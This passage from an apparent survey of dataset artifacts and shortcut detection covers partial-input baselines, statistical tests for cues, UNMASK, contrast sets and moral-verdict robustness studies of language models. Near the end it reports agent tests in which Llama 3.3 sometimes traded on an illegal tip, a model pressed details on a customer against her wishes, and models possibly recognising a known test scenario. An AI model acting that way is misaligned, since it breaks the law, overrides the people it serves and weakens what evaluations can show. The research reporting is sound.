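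A baseline can also succeed because the labels follow a convention. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines benchmarks in which a model must find the step where an AI agent's task went wrong. In one of them, τ-bench, replaying the run confirmed a decisive step for only 11.1 percent of failures. When a failure has no clear cause, the benchmark's builders label the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step is almost always right. On the failures with a confirmed step, position predicted the label hardly better than chance.

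A strong baseline also doesn't prove that models trained on whole items use the cue. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4 percent on the easy items and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But some of the easy items might also be easy to label correctly by comparing the two sentences. For example, "There are animals outdoors" follows from a sentence about dogs in a field, so a model that read both might label it correctly without using the cue.

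In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models ignore context by rewriting it in 600 items so that the label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they moved the girl in the premise from a green field to the Sahara. A model that ignored the context would have kept its old answer. A model given the full input gave the new label 75 to 90 percent of the time for seven of the eight kinds of change, but only 42 percent of the time when the label changed from "neither" to "follows". It therefore used the context in most cases, despite the cues in its training data.

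Whether a model uses an available cue can depend on its training. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied 311 agent runs in which a benchmark's builders had inserted an error. A classifier that saw each step in isolation found the error in every run. In all but one run, the step with the error was also the last one with any recorded reasoning. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels lost 31 to 99 percentage points of accuracy. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9.

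A dataset can contain shortcuts even when a partial-input baseline scores poorly. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Each code word occurred equally often with every label, but each pair of code words identified one label exactly. The code words were therefore useless to a model that saw only one sentence, but a model that saw both could score 100 percent without understanding either.

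Real data can hide cues in the same way. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1 to 74.6 percent. In one case, the noun "camera" led the model to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction. Feng and colleagues call the extra word useless to humans, but people tend to smile for cameras, so the guess has some basis. On SICK, the hypothesis-only model did no better than always choosing the most frequent label, but Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation and the number of words shared by the two sentences were highly predictive.

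Choosing which part to show the model is harder for moral verdicts. Inference requires both sentences by design, but a single sentence of a moral story may contain a good reason for the verdict. In *Moral Stories*, a classifier that saw only the action was about 80 percent accurate, which is unsurprising for actions such as theft. The baseline is more informative if it sees only details that nearly everyone would consider irrelevant, such as a post's length, its formatting or the hour it was posted. A high score then suggests a confound, even if people disagree about the verdicts.

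### Counting words

A partial-input baseline shows that cues exist but doesn't name them, as *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such methods, points out. To find individual words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(label | word) / *p*(label) ].

The score is high if the label is much more common among items with the word than among all items. But a word that occurs only once appears with only one label, so it gets the highest possible score for that label. Researchers therefore ignore rare words or add invented counts to every total, in which case they have to decide how many to add.

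Gardner and colleagues replace this with a test based on their model of a biased annotator, who rejects a share *r* of the items that pair a word with the "wrong" label. The favoured label then accompanies the word at a rate of 1/(2 − *r*), which is 55.6 percent if the annotator rejects a fifth of the "wrong" pairings. More data leaves that rate unchanged but brings the observed rate closer to it. The variance of the observed rate is

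[(1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*)²] / *n*,

where *n* is the number of items with the word. The formula printed in the paper squares the first factor, which makes the variance about four times too small when *r* is 0.2. This slip does not affect the test, which uses the variance expected without any bias.

If *p̂* is the observed rate and *p*₀ the rate expected without bias, the test statistic is

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

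A larger *z* is stronger evidence that the word and the label are linked. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and testing each at the usual thresholds would produce many false alarms. Gardner and colleagues wanted at most a 1 percent chance of even one false alarm, so they set the significance level for each word at 0.01 divided by 28,000, which requires a *z* of about 4.96. The table shows how many times a word must occur for the expected rate to reach that threshold when there are two labels.

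| Share of "wrong" pairings rejected | Resulting rate | Occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | about 220 |
| 20% | 55.6% | about 2,000 |
| 5% | 51.3% | about 37,000 |

Even with 2,000 occurrences, the test would detect the 20 percent bias only about half the time, because the observed rate is as likely to fall below the expected rate as above it. Detecting the bias 90 percent of the time takes about 3,100 occurrences.

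The test ranks words differently from PMI. Suppose one word occurs three times in SNLI, always in contradictions, and another occurs 10,000 times, 40 percent of them in contradictions. With three equally common labels, *p*₀ is one third. The first word has the higher PMI, but the second has the higher *z*, at 14.1 compared with 2.4. Gardner and colleagues found that "for" and "to" had the highest *z* values for the label "neither", although the two words don't look suspicious. In a large enough dataset, even a trivial link between a word and a label will pass the threshold, so researchers should report the size of the difference as well as *z*.

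These weaker links still seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. On average, the 50 words with the highest *z* for a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the 50 words with the lowest. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the effect could be smaller in full sentences.

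Adding annotators can help where adding items does not. If each annotator favours different words, their habits tend to cancel out as the number of annotators grows. But habits they share, for instance because they all read the same instructions, remain no matter how many annotators there are.

### When two groups respond differently to a cue

The test assumes one label per item, but contested items have several. Before using the test on them, researchers need to decide whose labels to count and set *p*₀ to the label's overall rate in the collection.

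Suppose the narrator expresses self-doubt in 400 of a dataset's stories, with phrases such as "maybe I overreacted". Five people from group A and five from group B judge each story. For the stories with self-doubt, group A answers "at fault" 70 percent of the time and group B 50 percent. For the stories without it, both groups give that answer 50 percent of the time.

Pooling all 4,000 labels gives a rate of 60 percent, and

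*z* = (0.6 − 0.5) / √(0.25/4,000) = 12.6.

This value is too high because it treats the labels as independent. Ten people who read the same story react to the same events, so their answers tend to agree. If any two labels on the same story have a correlation of ρ, and each story has *m* labels, the variance of the rate is larger by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With ρ = 0.4 and *m* = 10, the factor is 4.6. The 4,000 labels carry only as much information as about 870 independent ones, and *z* falls to 12.6/√4.6 = 5.9. The table shows the same calculation for each group, which contributes five labels per story.

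| Labels counted | "At fault" | *z* if labels were independent | *z* with a correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 60% | 12.6 | 5.9 |
| Group A | 70% | 17.9 | 11.1 |
| Group B | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The link is strong in group A and absent in group B, but pooling the groups makes it look moderate for annotators in general.

The size of an "artifact" in pooled labels also depends partly on who was recruited. If 80 percent of the annotators came from group A, the rate would be 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66 percent. If only 20 percent did, it would be 54 percent. With the same number of labels and the same correlation, *z* would be 9.4 in the first case and 2.4 in the second. At a threshold of 4.96, a project would report an artifact only in the first case, even though the stories and each group's judgments are the same in both.

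Separating the groups still doesn't show whether self-doubt is a reason for anyone's verdict. Members of group A may take "maybe I overreacted" as an admission of guilt. Or narrators who shouted at somebody may be more likely to express doubt, and group A may object to the shouting. Both explanations predict the 70 percent. Group B's 50 percent is also ambiguous, because half its members might hold self-doubt against the narrator while the other half count it in the narrator's favour.

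### Baselines for label distributions

A partial-input baseline also has to change when each item has a label distribution instead of a single label. Accuracy is then the wrong score. Researchers can measure how far a model's predicted probabilities *m*ₖ are from the shares of annotators *s*ₖ who gave each label *k*, for instance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σₖ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ/*m*ₖ).

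The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted distribution and the distribution of people's labels is zero if the two match exactly. *Capturing Label Distribution* (2021) reports this measure along with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of it. The baseline also has to change, from always predicting the most frequent label to always predicting the average label distribution for the whole dataset. The partial input contains a cue to people's judgements if a model that sees only that part has a lower average divergence than this baseline on new items.

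The two ways of scoring can give completely different results. Suppose half the stories in each of two datasets mention money, and a baseline's only input is whether a story mentions it.

| | "At fault", money | "At fault", no money | Gain in accuracy on majority labels | Fall in divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 90% | 60% | none | 0.063 |
| Second dataset | 52% | 48% | 50 points | 0.0008 |

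In the first dataset, the majority label is "at fault" for every story, so knowing whether a story mentions money cannot improve accuracy, even though mentioning money shifts people's answers by 30 percentage points. In the second dataset, whether a story mentions money predicts every majority label, but the shift is only 4 points. Measured by divergence, the cue is about 80 times as informative in the first dataset as in the second.

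Measuring shares takes many annotators. With five per story, chance alone adds about 0.11 to the average divergence in the first dataset, more than the whole effect of the cue. With a hundred, it adds about 0.005. On average, this amount is the same for every model tested on the same stories, so researchers can still compare two models by subtracting their divergences. However, even a perfect model is unlikely to reach zero.

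Few datasets have that many labels. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) introduced ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels for each of about 4,600 items, and *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) still uses it to compare models with human label distributions. ChaosNLI's builders chose items for their ambiguity, so a cue may be stronger or weaker there than in the datasets the items came from.

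If annotators belong to known groups, researchers can train a separate baseline on each group's label distribution. In the self-doubt example, a model given only that cue would improve on the average distribution for group A but not for group B. Researchers can also train a baseline to predict how much annotators disagree. If the topic alone predicts disagreement, a model trained on the dataset could learn to be uncertain about every story on that topic, including the clear ones.

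### Naming cues automatically

Word counts miss cues that no single word expresses, such as a sarcastic tone, and researchers who test for particular cues find only the ones they thought of. Some recent tools use language models to name cues instead. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed one in *What's In My Human Feedback?* for preference data, in which people choose the better of two responses to a prompt. They removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics problems, so most of the remaining choices were matters of taste or judgement.

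Their method first converts each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracts one list from the other, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that must reconstruct its input from a few active features. This one had 32 features, about four of which were active for a typical pair. A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, after allowing for differences in length.

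The second step includes a check in which another language model uses each feature's description to label 300 further pairs. The researchers keep the description only if those labels correlate significantly with the feature. This filters out descriptions that are no better than chance, but a correlation of roughly 0.2 would pass. Movva and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as a starting point and reading examples.

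The features captured about two thirds of the improvement over chance that a conventional preference model achieved. On LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. The same feature could have opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. A developer who combined these datasets would train a model on contradictory preferences.

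Movva and colleagues also estimated how much a feature's effect varies between individuals, in a dataset that identifies its annotators. If *y* = 1 means that the first response won, their model is

P(*y* = 1) = σ(α + β*ⱼ*,*ₐ* *z**ⱼ* + γℓ),

where σ converts a score into a probability, *z**ⱼ* is the difference between the responses on feature *j*, and ℓ is the difference in length. Each annotator *a* has a separate slope β*ⱼ*,*ₐ*, and the standard deviation of these slopes, τ*ⱼ*, measures how much people differ. It was 0.42 for writing in paragraphs instead of bulleted lists and at most 0.22 for any other feature. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs. This approach can reveal a split like the one between groups A and B without anyone having to define the groups beforehand.

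A named cue is still only an association. In the same dataset, responses that emphasised sustainability had a 34-point lower chance of winning. The researchers read these responses and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the users had asked. Dislike of environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75 percent of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A model trained on these choices could still learn to avoid the subject, even when a user needs to hear about it.

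Names can also make a feature seem more meaningful than it is. *SparseRM* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to TruthfulQA, a dataset of true and false answers. The paper interprets one of the most prominent features, named "Negation or disagreement", as part of the model's mechanism for judging whether a statement is correct. That may be right, but negation also predicted the contradiction label in SNLI, and the name would be just as accurate if the feature responded only to words such as "no" and "not".

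## Editing items to test what a model relies on

A model trained on data in which the word "no" predicts contradictions may or may not rely on that word. Researchers can test this by removing the word and comparing the model's answers to the original and edited items.

### Cues written as code

*UNMASK* applies this idea to cues that nobody has listed in advance. The researchers gave GPT-4o 5,000 items from a dataset, in small batches and without the labels, and had it propose surface patterns. Each proposal came with a line of code that returns true or false for any item, such as a check for whether the two sentences of an inference item share more than two words. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code against its description, and GPT-4o rewrote any code that failed.

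The researchers then used odds ratios to see which cues predict a label. If 75 percent of the items with a cue are contradictions, the odds are 3 to 1. If 50 percent of the items without it are contradictions, the odds are 1 to 1, so the odds ratio is 3. A cue had to reach an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass a significance test, corrected for the number of tests, on 70 percent of the items and then again on the other 30 percent. Repeating both checks removes most cues that stood out by luck. On MultiNLI, the process began with 625 proposed cues, of which 172 were distinct and had working code. The researchers kept the ten that scored best on a mix of strength, frequency and how reliably they predicted the label.

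The steps so far use only the data. To screen a trained model for a cue that predicts "contradicts", the researchers take items that contain the cue but have a different label, and check whether the model answers "contradicts" more often on these than on items without the cue. This step treats the dataset's labels as correct, so it would be unreliable on contested items. However, all ten cues passed it on both the inference and toxicity data, so leaving it out would not have changed which cues reached the final test.

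In that final test, GPT-4o rewrites items to remove the cue while keeping the label. The code confirms that the cue has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new version without seeing the old label. If the two labels match, the researchers keep the edit and calculate

Δ*p* = *p*(label | edited item) − *p*(label | original item),

where *p* is the model's probability for the label that the cue predicts. They count the cue as confirmed if this probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. For the inference data, the language models' work cost less than ten dollars.

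### Which cues the models used

The researchers tested BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from 2018 and 2019 that developers often train as classifiers. They confirmed nine of the ten inference cues on BERT and six on RoBERTa, and got the same result each time they retrained the models. The table shows five of the ten cues.

| Cue | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Average change in probability | Confirmed on |
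|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | follows | 3.49 | −15.0 points | both models |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | neither | 3.26 | −11.1 points | both models |
| The second sentence contains a negation | contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 points | both models |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first sentence, "never" or "always" in the second | contradicts | 3.35 | −6.7 points | BERT only |
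| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 points | neither model |

Both models learned from the same data, so no test on the data alone could have found the difference between them.

It is unclear whether the models use the cue in the last row. *UNMASK* interprets the result as showing that even a very strong correlation can leave a model unaffected. But the cue was so rare that the researchers had only 27 edited pairs for the test. They calculated that it had a 34 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. That effect was slightly larger than the one in the row above, which had 75 pairs and passed.

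The same process found ten cues in each of two collections of film reviews. Each cue was a group of words, such as "superb" and "excellent" or "worst" and "terrible". Thirteen of the twenty cues occurred often enough to test on BERT, and the tests confirmed none of them as shortcuts. Removing them changed the model's probabilities by less than one percentage point on average. The researchers had expected this because reviewers use such words to express the sentiment that the labels record, so a working method should not report them as shortcuts.

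This result shows only that BERT does not need these particular words when the rest of the review conveys the same sentiment, not that it ignores them. Each edit had to preserve the review's sentiment, so a review that lost "superb" still praised the film in other ways that the model could rely on. When the researchers instead erased the information about eight of these cues from the model's internal representation, its accuracy fell from 92 to 72 percent.

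### Identity terms, insults and refusals

The toxicity data came from CivilComments, a large collection of online comments with separate marks for those that mention any of eight identity groups. *UNMASK* did not use these marks, but six of its ten cues contained words for the groups, together covering all except "male" and "female". A simple count of single words produced ten insults and no words for the groups. Editing out the identity words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 percentage points on average, even though the edits were meant to leave the label unchanged.

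These figures are upper limits, because each edit removed as many of the known cues as possible. A comment that mentions a religion, repeats "you" and contains "stupid" may lose all three cues at once, and the whole fall then counts towards each. With these combined edits, the researchers confirmed all ten cues on both models. When they removed one cue at a time on BERT, all but interjections still passed.

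The largest fall, 67 points, came from removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". *UNMASK* counts these as a spurious cue, although many annotators would give them as their reason for calling a comment toxic. Requiring an edit to preserve the label doesn't establish that the cue is spurious, because a single label can stay the same while opinion changes a great deal. If 95 percent of readers found a comment toxic with the insult and 60 percent without it, the label would be "toxic" both times, but 35 of the 67 points would match a real change in how readers see the comment. A reviewer audited 50 of the toxicity edits and found that 49 had kept their label, which does not rule out such changes in opinion.

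The researchers also searched for cues in RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses, without testing any model. When a prompt involved personal information, a response containing a refusal phrase was always preferred, with an odds ratio of 161. In mathematics, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 23. In another part of the benchmark, responses of more than 300 words were usually rejected. For a set of prompts that required following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate cues passed.

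The refusal was probably the reason people preferred those responses, whereas a friendly opening doesn't indicate whether the mathematics is right. The statistics cannot distinguish these cases. The only safeguard is that GPT-4o is told to propose patterns that are not essential to the task, but it still proposed "superb" for film reviews and "idiot" for toxic comments. For moral verdicts, a language model would be deciding which features are relevant, which is what people disagree about most.

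The method also cannot find cues that nobody can write as a line of code, such as sarcasm, topic or writing style. In a moral story, the code could find the word "sorry" but not an apology that avoids the word.

### Heatmaps in place of edits

Attribution methods divide a model's output score among the parts of the input, without requiring a list of cues. Researchers can display the result as a heatmap. For a classifier that adds up weighted words, each word's share is its weight times its prominence, *wx*. In a neural network, layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score backwards from the output. Each unit in a layer receives a share in proportion to what it contributed to the next layer, until every pixel or word has a number. These numbers add up to the original score.

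Delzer and Bender show heatmaps from a classifier that sorted faces into smiling and not smiling. All the photographs had a watermark, which was usually bolder on the smiling faces, and for some photographs the heatmap highlighted the watermark instead of the mouth. No one can inspect thousands of heatmaps, so spectral relevance analysis groups similar ones. Each group may correspond to a different strategy, such as relying on the mouth or on the watermark. In their reproducibility study of image classifiers, Delzer and Bender found that this grouping struggled when the features were complex or when very few items lacked the usual link between cue and label.

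A heatmap requires no correct label, but it leaves more to interpretation than an edit. If it highlights the word "lied" in a story, the model may be reacting to the word or to the deception, since both are in the same place. Replacing the word with a description of the lie would help separate the two.

### Edits that should change the answer

*UNMASK* uses its edits as an invariance test, in which the answer should stay the same. Matt Gardner and colleagues introduced the term "contrast set" in 2020 for a set of small edits that should change the answer. For example, "The man's coat is yellow" follows from "A man in a yellow raincoat is waiting for a bus". Changing "bus" to "taxi" tests invariance, because the coat sentence still follows. Changing "yellow" to "green" in the raincoat sentence produces a contrast, because the two sentences then contradict each other. Srikanth and Rudinger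 were also testing for a contrast when they moved the girl on the ox from a field to the Sahara.

Researchers need both invariance tests and contrast tests, because a model that always outputs "follows" passes every invariance test, and a model that changes its output after any edit passes many contrast tests.

Invariance tests are easier to apply to dilemmas because some changes should not affect anyone's answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave models crash scenarios based on the Moral Machine and asked which of two outcomes was better. Renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed between 20 and 53 percent of the answers, depending on the model. Part of this change was due to chance, because the models sampled their answers at random from the likely ones. The four models were also mostly small and are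 now old.

Dependence on option labels can also produce a false finding about a model's moral preferences. Oh and Demberg re-examined an earlier study's scenarios and found that about 75 percent of those comparing men with women put the men in Case 1. One model chose Case 1 more often than Case 2, so it appeared to prefer saving men. When the researchers placed each group in each position equally often, several models no longer showed clear preferences on many of the features being compared.

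### Who labels an edited story

Contrast tests are harder to apply to moral stories because somebody has to supply the new label. Suppose a researcher deletes the sentence about the chewed sofa from the story about the sister's dog. The poster now has less reason to refuse, but whether the verdict should become "at fault" depends on whether the reader thinks people owe their sisters such favours. Researchers who build contrast sets, including some for ethics data, often write the edits and the new labels themselves. If the story is contested, their own judgement becomes the reference standard, even if they don't say so.

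A panel can label the edited story instead. Researchers show the original to one random group of readers and the edited version to another, so that nobody can see what changed. They then compare the two label distributions, for example with

*d* = ½ Σₖ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|,

where *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ are the shares of readers who gave label *k* to the original and to the edited version. The result is the smallest share of readers who would have to change their answer to turn one distribution into the other.

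The table gives invented results for the dog story, with 100 readers per version.

| | NTA | YTA | ESH | NAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 30% | 25% | 5% |
| Without the sofa | 30% | 45% | 20% | 5% |

The most frequent tag changes from NTA to YTA, which looks like a complete reversal. If the tags are merged, it looks like no change, because the poster is at fault both times, by 55 to 45 and then by 65 to 35. The distance *d* is 15 percentage points, so the edit appears to have moved about one reader in seven.

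Part of any such distance is due to chance. Two groups of 100 people who read exactly the same version of this story would differ by about 9 points on average, so 15 points is only moderate evidence that the deletion mattered. With 20 readers per group, chance alone would produce about 20 points, making the comparison useless for a single story. Researchers can measure the chance difference directly by giving the unedited story to two groups. Once they know how much the edit changes people's responses, they can test whether it changes a model's responses by a similar amount.

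### Flip rates and the noise floor

Models also change their answers by chance, so a change after an edit is only weak evidence that the edit caused it until researchers know how often the model changes its answer without one, a rate called the noise floor. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva designed their study of moral verdicts around this rate, and their design is a good template for testing models when no verdict is correct.

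In one study, Gemini 2.5 Flash made eleven edited versions of each of 2,939 posts that appeared on r/AmItheAsshole between January and March 2025.

- Three surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added one, such as a remark about the weather.
- Two point-of-view edits retold the story either in the first person without the forum's jargon, or in the third person about "the main person".
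- Six persuasion edits inserted a remark meant to shift the blame, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts. Both judged that every post preserved the central conflict, and 94 percent passed all the other checks.

Four other models then judged every edited post, giving about 129,000 verdicts. Each model also judged each original post three times, and its most frequent verdict served as the baseline. A verdict on an edited post counts as a flip if it differs from that baseline. The table shows the flip rates beside the noise floor, which is the share of original posts on which the model's three verdicts differed.

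| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have no more effect than noise, since the 7.5 percent flip rate is within the range of the models' noise floors, 4 to 13 percent. But the flip rates for GPT-4.1 and Claude are above their own floors. The two columns also measure different things. Suppose a model gives its usual verdict on a post 90 percent of the time and a single other verdict otherwise. Three runs will not all agree 27 percent of the time, but a fourth run will differ from the majority of the first three only 12 percent of the time.

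With two possible verdicts, the first of these figures is always between one and a half and three times the second. A floor of 8.3 percent therefore corresponds to a flip rate of about 3 to 5.5 percent from repetition alone. Surface edits probably had a small effect of their own. A later study could avoid the problem by running the original a fourth time and counting flips the same way as for the edited versions. The effect of point of view is far above the floor on either calculation.

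A model's inconsistency on a post also helps predict whether an edit will flip its verdict. The researchers ran each model 15 times on each of 200 posts and calculated the entropy of its verdicts on a scale from 0 (always the same verdict) to 1 (all five equally often). A model that gives one verdict ten times and another five times scores about 0.4. At that score, the predicted chance of a flip was 35 to 55 percent, compared with 15 to 25 percent at a score of 0.05.

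### Changing how the model answers

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the answer protocol, or how they asked for the verdict, without changing the story. The usual protocol asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. Another asked for the explanation first, and a third moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, which developers use for standing instructions. These changes add no moral evidence, yet on a sample of 1,200 original and edited posts, two protocols gave the same verdict only 67.6 percent of the time on average. Models designed to reason at length before answering also changed their verdicts, with an overall flip rate of 19.4 percent on the same sample.

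The researchers conclude that protocol matters more than any change to the story. The comparison is not quite fair, because the sample was less stable than the full collection to begin with. It contained equal numbers of four verdicts, as judged by GPT-4.1. Verdicts that blame only the other party flip least, and they made up a quarter of the sample but over half of the full collection. Protocol clearly has a large effect, but ranking it against point of view would require testing both on the same posts.

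When the models received only the story, with no instruction to judge it, they blamed the narrator in 9 percent of cases, compared with 38 percent under the usual protocol. Many replies offered support and practical advice instead. A language model sorted these replies into verdicts, and two people who checked a sample agreed with each other only 66 percent of the time, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is large. A dataset builder using a model as an annotator would get different labels depending on where they put the instructions.

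### Is point of view irrelevant?

A changed verdict shows a shortcut only if the edit should have made no difference. Point of view is arguably irrelevant because changing it leaves the events the same. Someone asking for advice about a quarrel would be surprised if the verdict depended on whether they wrote "I" or "the main person". Of the 2,939 dilemmas, 37.9 percent kept the same verdict under surface edits but got a different one when the point of view changed.

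But who tells a story can be evidence about what happened. A first-person narrator has an interest in the verdict, so a sensible reader might suspect them of leaving out their worst moments. In the third person, the same account reads as though a neutral observer had vouched for it. In the study, these edits moved verdicts away from blaming one person and towards blaming everyone or no one, as a reader might do with a more detached account. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such rewrites can change how responsible people seem, how clear their intentions are and how close the reader feels to them.

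The edits changed more than the point of view. In the published third-person example, "he gave me his old gaming chair" becomes "their partner gave the main person an old gaming chair", which removes the man's gender as well as the first person. The first-person version ends with "Am I at fault?" instead of "AITA", which is a different question because a person can be within their rights and still behave like an asshole. Although this version kept the narrator's "I", it flipped 21.3 percent of verdicts, compared with 27.3 percent for the third-person version. Much of the effect may therefore come from the wording of the question and the loss of the forum's style.

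Editing each feature separately could settle part of this. One version would change only the pronouns, another only the final question, and a third only the jargon. Readers' verdicts on the same versions would show whether people also respond to each change.

The persuasion edits are even harder to classify, because they add information. In one post, the narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. The edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three models then blamed him. Across all posts, this kind of self-justification raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, although it was meant to lower it. Saying that other people disapproved raised the share by 4.3 points. A reader could defend both increases, since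 refusing to consider one's own faults may be part of the wrong, and friends who know the whole story may have good grounds for their opinion. The flip rate of 10.8 percent therefore measures how sensitive the models' verdicts are to these edits, not how often the models are wrong.

### Newer models and harder tests

Developers have since replaced all four of these models, so the percentages describe systems from 2024 and early 2025. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models acted as agents in three invented situations and had to decide whether to take a particular action. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to intervene, but it has instructions to wait for a manager's approval.

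The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each situation at five levels of seriousness and ran every combination 100 times. To measure stability, they calculated the variance *s*² of the action rate across the five paraphrases at each level and subtracted the variance that chance alone would produce:

*S* = 1 − √( mean over levels of max(0, *s*² − *p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/100) / 0.30 ),

where *p̄* is the average rate at that level and 0.30 is the largest variance that five rates can have. If the rates at every level were 45, 48, 50, 52 and 55 percent, chance would explain all the variation, and *S* would be 1. If they were 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90 percent, *S* would be 0.36. This builds the noise floor into the score, so a model is not penalised for variation that comes only from the number of runs.

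Paraphrasing shifted every model's action rate by at least 46 percentage points at some level of the test. The largest shift was 99 points, which took a model from almost always acting to almost never acting. These are the largest gaps at any single level, so they are weak evidence of typical behaviour, and the test used only three situations. The paper doesn't describe any check by human readers that the paraphrases were morally equivalent, though a difference in wording that justified a 99-point shift would be hard to miss.

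Libert and colleagues also tested for contrasts without deciding what an agent should do in a dilemma. As the leak becomes more serious, a model may intervene more often or less often, but its rate should move in only one direction. This test requires agreement only about which leak is more serious. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and situation, the rates came close to meeting this condition. The researchers also wrote versions without a dilemma, in which everyone involved wants the same thing, for instance because the manager approves the intervention. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often failed this test in a situation about a bank's data policy. It insisted on giving a customer specific details even after learning that the documents contained errors and that the customer would rather read the policy online.

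### When an answer never changes

Perfect stability can be as hard to interpret as instability. In a separate test, Libert and colleagues used a published scenario in which an AI share-trading agent receives an illegal tip. They varied the formatting, the wording, and the names of the company, manager and tools. Llama 3.3 traded on the tip in 0 percent of runs with some versions and 88.7 percent with others. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B committed no violations in 27,000 trials.

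These three models may have a robust disposition against insider trading that no change of names or wording affects. Or they may have learned to recognise this well-known scenario in training and refuse whenever they see it. Libert and colleagues point out that they cannot tell which explanation is right from their data, because every version kept the structure of the original. If the models are recognising the scenario, its structure is itself the shortcut, and no invariance test that preserves that structure could reveal the problem.

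A contrast edit might show whether a model understands what is wrong with insider trading. Suppose the company had announced the news publicly an hour before the agent received the tip, so that trading on it was legal. A model with that understanding should now be willing to trade, while one that had only learned to recognise the scenario would probably still refuse. A refusal could also come from general caution about trading, so researchers would need to test the same model on an ordinary trade with no tip.

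## Comparing a model's reliance with people's

To measure a model's excess reliance on a feature, researchers have to compare how the feature affects the model's judgments with how it affects people's. Preference data suit this comparison because they record which of two responses people chose, not which one was correct.

### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one an annotator preferred. Developers train a reward model on many such pairs so that it can give any response a numerical score, and then train a chatbot to write responses that score highly. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts scores into choices. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two responses, then

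P(people choose A over B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*t*)).

Responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities the same.

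The formula treats disagreement as random. If 60 percent of annotators choose A, the best-fitting lead for A is 0.41 points, whether each annotator is unsure or the group is firmly divided. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that most disagreements in preference data come from factors such as an underspecified task or the style of the responses, and that standard reward models fail to account for them.

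*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier findings that annotators chose the longer response in 56 to 63 percent of pairs in open datasets, and that this mild imbalance became a strong correlation between length and score in reward models. But annotators may have preferred the extra information in longer responses rather than the length itself. Counting how often they chose the longer response cannot show which they preferred, and the same problem applies to the refusals and friendly openings that *UNMASK* found in preference data.

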